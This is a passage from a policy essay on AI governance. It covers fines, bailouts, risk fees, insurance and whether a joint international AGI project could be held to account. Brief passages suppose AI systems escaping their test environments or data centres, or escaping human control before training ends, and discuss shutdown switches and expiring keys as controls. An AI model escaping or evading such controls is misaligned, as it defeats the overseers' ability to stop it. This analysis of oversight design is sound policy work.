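| European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher; withdrawal of a model | In force since August 2026 |
| California | Up to $1 million per violation of its law on frontier AI | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
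| FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Investigation under way |
| White House accord | Nothing | Voluntary |

A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined at most $1.2 billion in Europe. That equals two and a half days of OpenAI's commitments, which average $175 billion a year. Withdrawing a model from the European market would hurt a company much more, and Europeans could use a competitor's model in the meantime. It is unclear whether the Commission would order that against an American company during a trade dispute.

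California's law would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of those it defines involve death or injury. The state can also penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety plan, which may be more useful.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order. A first case against an AI developer would therefore probably end in an order to change its conduct. The main threat would be a fine for breaking that order, which the FTC would have to be willing to impose. Prosecutors in a similar position with Boeing settled a second time after concluding that the company had broken its first settlement.

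The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September carries no penalty, so the government would have to use some other law to punish a company that broke it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point plan that includes independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In November the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still working with them on common standards and said more companies might join.

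### Bailout or backlash

Trout asks whether AI developers could be subject to charity hazard and names two conditions for it. An accident would have to be bad enough to prompt an emergency government response, and the government would have to consider the industry too important to lose. He thinks the first condition holds until developers can rule out disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or agents that disable critical infrastructure. He considers the second increasingly likely, because American administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to security and the economy.

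The government can help a company without giving it cash. If the government contains the damage and compensates the victims, the developer avoids costs it would otherwise owe. Favourable loans or contracts afterwards would have a similar effect. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services at first.

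An accident might instead turn the public against AI and bring harsh new restrictions. Trout argues that charity hazard is less likely to the extent that developers expect such a backlash. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its owners would lose $20 billion if an accident led to a bailout and all $100 billion if it led to a backlash. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $200 million a year to owners who are sure of a bailout and $1 billion to owners who are sure of a backlash. Owners who think the two equally likely would pay up to $600 million a year.

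A government can rescue a company and also regulate it more strictly. After Fukushima, Japan rescued TEPCO and set up a stricter regulator that kept reactors idle for years. Owners who keep their shares in a rescued company may therefore still lose much of its future profit.

Backlash after an accident hurts careful developers as well as the one that caused it. If five developers are each worth 100 billion and new restrictions halve their value, the industry loses 250 billion, but the developer that caused the accident loses only 50 billion. Trout describes this as a free-rider problem. He also points out that well-meaning developers can misjudge a danger, and that this becomes more likely to happen at least once as more of them decide separately. If each of the five has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at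 least one will release it. Competition therefore makes each developer easier to punish but also makes an accident more likely.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Governments could avoid having to choose between punishment and rescue by collecting the money before anything goes wrong. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the state indemnify developers against disasters too large to insure and make them pay for it:

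1. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
2. At regular intervals, perhaps every year, it surveys experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is for a system trained with a given amount of computing power.
3. Any developer that trains a system above a certain size pays a fee for each training run, based on those estimates.
4. The government spends the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research.

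If the experts put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, a fair fee would be $500 million. A developer that convinced them it had halved the risk would immediately save $250 million, whatever it expected the government to do after an accident. The method could even set a fee for disasters that nobody would survive, after which no court or government could collect anything.

Developers would be tempted to play down the risks. Trout would therefore leave each developer's own answers out of the calculation of its fee, ensure that most respondents were independent, and fine collusion. He would also pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which everyone gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer. An estimate earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If 30 percent choose an answer that respondents expected only 20 percent to choose, those who chose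 it earn more. People tend to treat their own view as a sign of what others think, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted, provided that most others are honest too.

The government would divide the research money by adding more to projects that several developers support. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give 1 million each, the project receives 16 million, of which the government pays 12 million. If a single developer gives 4 million, the government adds nothing. The rule suits safety research because every developer benefits from the research and would prefer the others to pay for it.

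The weakest part of the scheme is the link between the fee and a developer's behaviour. Trout criticises the old indemnity fees for American nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. His own fee would depend on computing power. Two developers training equally large systems would pay the same unless the experts could tell which was more careful, and much of that evidence is inside the companies. The estimates would also be guesses about events that have never happened, and a tenfold error in the probability would cause a tenfold error in the fee.

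By December 2025 Trout favoured private insurance. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea, although he says it did not fund the research. Under his proposal, a few leading developers would have to buy at least about 2 billion dollars of cover for named catastrophes, and they could not use an insurance company of their own. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above 500 million, so developers would have to form a joint insurer, as nuclear operators did, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of cover for smaller policies. At 10 percent, 2 billion of cover would cost 200 million a year. That cover would pay for less than half of 1 percent of a 500 billion dollar disaster, so most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections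 and conditions.

Both schemes need an authority that will stop developers who have not paid from training a system. That threat is more credible than a threat to close a service, because no customer depends on an untrained system. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks while ChatGPT kept working.

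## Whether an indispensable joint AI project would escape consequences

If one AI developer has to stop work, its customers can turn to another. They would lose that option if governments merged the leading developers into one project that alone built the most capable systems. Supporters want such a project largely because it would have no competitors to race against. But without competitors, nobody could replace it, so the governments that own it might find it hard to punish.

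### What people have proposed

The phrase "CERN for AI" can mean several things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a centre that lends computing power to researchers, one that studies how to control AI, and one that trains the most advanced models. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, used the phrase in urging scientists to organise a joint response to AI. Governments could close a research centre for a year without much harm, as ITER's delays show. Only a centre that trains the most advanced models is likely to become indispensable.

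*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out an early plan for such a centre. Only the consortium could develop advanced AI, and its members would ban the work everywhere else. In September 2026, Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* called instead for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which he defines as AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control.

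Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, uses a different model. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned a global system of communications satellites. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work, would also serve mainly commercial customers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a tentative design with a draft treaty:

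- The founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, can join later.
- Members stop training frontier systems, the most capable ones, outside the project. Countries that refuse to stop lose all AI-related trade with members.
- The project owns the models and hires one or more companies to build them.
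- The United States holds 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that follow the rules get 10 percent, and later investors can buy the remaining 23 percent. Profits and votes follow the shares, but companies cannot vote.
- Half of the computing power is in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country have access to switches that can shut the data centres down.

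Other writers consider a project under one government. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how to make an American project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with little confidence, that merging Western developers would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

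### Would the members be lenient?

The argument that such a project would escape consequences has four premises:

1. The members come to depend on the project.
2. Nobody can penalise it without the members' approval.
3. Its staff expect the members to be lenient.
4. Staff who expect leniency take less care.

Members could come to depend on the project, both because their companies, hospitals and armed forces would use the systems it had already built and because they might need its next system to stay ahead of a rival state. They would not depend on it at the start, and even later they could halt the training of a new system while the old one kept running. Similarly, France could close some of EDF's reactors because the others kept running.

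Forethought's design would increase the members' dependence because they would give up their own frontier training. After some years they might have few engineers and data centres left to restart it. The project could then ask for more money whenever it fell behind, like the monopoly in Segal's model that gains by staying weak.

Whether the members must approve every penalty depends on the rules. Under Forethought's draft treaty, enforcing the project's agreements takes two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent, so it could block any penalty. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to decide alone. The design in Forethought's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that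 condition.

A fine on the project would do little even if it passed, because the members, as the main owners, would be paying most of it to themselves. Fining a contractor would be more effective, because its shareholders would bear the cost.

An objecting member could also threaten to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting states withdraw from such agreements in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. If the United States left Forethought's project, half of the project's computing power would be on American territory. ITER's members cannot vote to set aside French nuclear safety law. An American regulator could have similar power over an AI project on American soil, but the US government would be the project's largest owner.

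Staff might still expect the members to spare the project and punish individuals. Dismissal would be a harsher penalty than it is today, because a researcher who lost her job could not do the same work anywhere else in the member countries. But the members would have no rival developer to recruit a replacement from, so the few people with rare knowledge would have the best reason to expect leniency.

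Expecting leniency is unlikely to make staff careless about a catastrophe, since it would kill or ruin them too, even if their employers forgave them. It is more likely to lead to smaller failures, such as skipped tests, poor security and late reports. People who think a system is harmless have little fear of either catastrophe or punishment. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without strong safeguards, a project's incentives will favour people who are less cautious about the danger. If cautious researchers lose arguments and promotions, care could decline even if nobody expects leniency.

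### Is it easier to stop without a rival?

The strongest reply to the argument is that a project with no rivals loses less by pausing. A company that stops work for three months may lose customers to competitors, but a monopoly's customers have to wait. Forethought wants a monopoly largely for this reason, and thinks that pauses of only a few months might be very valuable. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could use one set of danger thresholds for deciding when to stop. Competition tends to weaken the thresholds that companies set for themselves. She notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

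A rival state outside the project would restore much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If Chinese developers kept working, three two-month pauses would cut that lead to about one month. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the lead, according to Forethought's 2024 analysis, but China might pool its own resources in response, and bureaucracy might slow the joint project. Leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

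*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the danger to everyone does not affect each side's decision. Suppose the members think a training run has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a rival would carry out an equally dangerous run if they held back. Stopping would leave the risk at 2 percent and lose them the lead, so they would continue. If they thought the rival had only a 50 percent chance of going ahead, stopping would cut the risk to 1 percent. The danger is therefore irrelevant to their decision only if the rival is certain to proceed and is no more careful than they are.

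In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and warn the United States against provoking a race. If they are right, the members could safely pause more often than they think, but the members might not believe it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so the two sides may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

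Another reply is that a public project has no shareholders' profits to protect. This is true of a project that a government owns and runs, but under Forethought's proposal, members and private investors would share profits and the contractors would be companies. Even without a profit motive, prestige and careers can be reasons to keep going. A director who has promised several governments the first AGI has a lot to lose from a long delay, even if her budget is secure.

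### Stopping work before an accident

Punishment after a catastrophe would deter little even if the members were strict, because a company that nobody would rescue could still pay for only a fraction of the harm. Trout adds that governments are also judgment-proof if the disaster threatens human survival. Hardening the project's budget constraint would therefore do little to prevent the worst accidents.

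Trout discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to punish smaller accidents more heavily if they are related to a disaster that nobody could pay for. For example, a developer whose model briefly escaped its test environment might have to pay far more than the damage it caused. Trout doubts that courts could estimate the relationship reliably, and thinks developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on precautions. If the members gave a joint project legal immunity, courts might not be able to hear such cases.

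The power to stop work beforehand matters more, but a delay would hurt the members themselves, so they might be as reluctant to refuse permission as to impose a penalty. The voting rule can make a difference. If a penalty needs two-thirds of the votes, the United States can block it. If every large training run needed two-thirds to begin, the United States would need 14.7 percentage points beyond its own 52. The other eight founders hold only 15 points in total, so all of them would have to agree unless later members supplied the missing votes.

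Forethought's draft does not list starting a training run among the decisions that need a two-thirds vote, so the United States could approve one alone. It would still have to follow a general safety policy approved by a two-thirds vote. Adding training runs to that list would be a small change to the treaty, but it would require those who wanted to proceed to persuade the others.

Hastings-Woodhouse also puts the burden on those who want to continue. Any engineer who suspected an extreme danger could have a run stopped at once through one designated official, just as workers at Toyota can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A board of technical experts would then decide whether to resume, which she suggests should take more than a simple majority. She recognises that somebody could use the right to stop work as sabotage, which is one reason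 for involving senior staff within about an hour.

Congress would give her board legal authority to refuse a run, whereas the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites can only make recommendations. A president could appoint less cautious members as terms ended, but under the model she recommends, the Senate would have to confirm them.

The members might also lose all power to punish the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government. The members could hardly threaten such an organisation, so any control over it would have to take effect before then.

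### An unsafe training run

Suppose the project's rules say that, before training passes a certain size, managers must test whether the new system could escape from its data centre. Two months into a six-month run, an engineer tells the members that managers skipped the tests. Doing them now would stop the run for three months and cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The catastrophe would cost the members 3,000 billion dollars and the rest of the world another 5,000 billion. Stopping would therefore reduce the expected loss by 15 billion dollars for the members and by 40 billion for the world as a whole.

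Delaying the benefits would cost the members 10 billion. If nobody else could build a comparable system, they would stop the run, because 10 billion is less than 15 billion. But if a rival state were close behind, stopping might raise its chance of overtaking them by five percentage points. If being overtaken would cost the members 400 billion, that adds 20 billion to the cost of stopping. The total would be 30 billion, so they would let the run continue.

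Now suppose the member countries have a second project, which did its tests and is a month behind. Waiting for its system would cost the members only 3 billion. Stopping the first project would raise the chance that the rival overtook both by only half a percentage point, and that added risk would cost another 2 billion. The members would stop the unsafe run because doing so would cost only 5 billion in total.

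The members might instead have given an outside body control of the computing power, so that the chips worked only while the body renewed their permission. If the body counted everyone's losses, it would compare the 40 billion with the members' 30 billion and stop the run against the members' wishes.

| Situation | Cost to members of stopping | Benefit to members | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
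| One project, no rival state | 10 billion | 15 billion | Members stop the run |
| One project, rival state close behind | 30 billion | 15 billion | Members let it continue |
| Two projects, rival state close behind | 5 billion | 15 billion | Members stop the run |
| One project, rival state close behind, outside body controls the chips | 30 billion | 15 billion | The body stops the run unless the members can overrule it |

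Members with one project and a close rival could still dismiss the managers if their deputies could finish the training run. They might also let training continue but forbid anyone to use the system until it passed the tests. That would leave some of the danger in place. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough system could escape human control before its training ended.

The outside body could enforce its refusal only if it controlled the chips. Finke describes proposals in which states could halt the use of one another's AI infrastructure by withholding a key, but he assumes in his own analysis that this technology will not be available. Without it, the United States could keep using the data centres on its own territory. Forethought's shutdown switches are meant to prevent that, but they may conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres to have no connection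 to outside networks, which would rule out a remote switch. Keys that expire and that officials must replace in person might solve both problems, if engineers could make the system hard to bypass.

The body would also need to be separate from the members that wanted the output. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an American-led partnership of allies with a separate international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But inspectors who bore none of the cost of delay might ignore the rival state. If stopping the run would have cost the members 50 billion instead of 30, the body would have been wrong to stop it, even counting everyone's losses.

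### Keeping a substitute without starting a race

A second project makes the members' threat to stop a run believable, but it also gives each project a competitor. Managers at both would know that a pause could let the other get ahead, so they might skip more tests. Whether the members would be safer with two projects depends largely on how many unsafe runs they hear about.

Suppose that two projects each start as many runs as a single project would, and that the members stop every unsafe run they hear about if they have a substitute project, but none if they don't. If they hear about half of the unsafe runs, two projects are safer than one only if each skips tests less often than the single project would. If they hear about 90 percent, two projects are safer even if each skips tests almost five times as often. Better reporting may therefore matter more for safety than whether there are one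 or two projects.

Competition may improve reporting. Forethought's 2024 analysis notes that rivals have reason to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose bad practice. A halt to the project is also a heavier penalty when a competitor can take the lead, so managers who expected the members to find out about skipped tests might skip fewer.

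The members could also make the operator replaceable without building a second project. Because Forethought's project would own its models, it could take an unsafe run away from one company and give it to another, much as the American government replaced Rockwell at Rocky Flats. But the new company would need time to learn the system, and it would have no recent experience of frontier training if the members had banned it outside the project, so they would probably have to employ two companies from the start. If both worked on the same models, neither would lose its lead by pausing, although Forethought warns that teams inside one project may still race.

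Keeping an older system in service would be cheaper, and it would protect hospitals and companies that relied on the project. It would not help members who feared that a rival state would build the next system first. The rival could remove that fear by joining, since each side could then watch the other's work and neither would fall behind during a joint pause. Forethought proposes inviting China as an ordinary member, assuming that the United States would not accept it as a founder. China would have to give up its own frontier training in return for a minority of the votes, and it would have no access to the shutdown switches. It might well decline, and the members would then still have to consider a rival before every pause.
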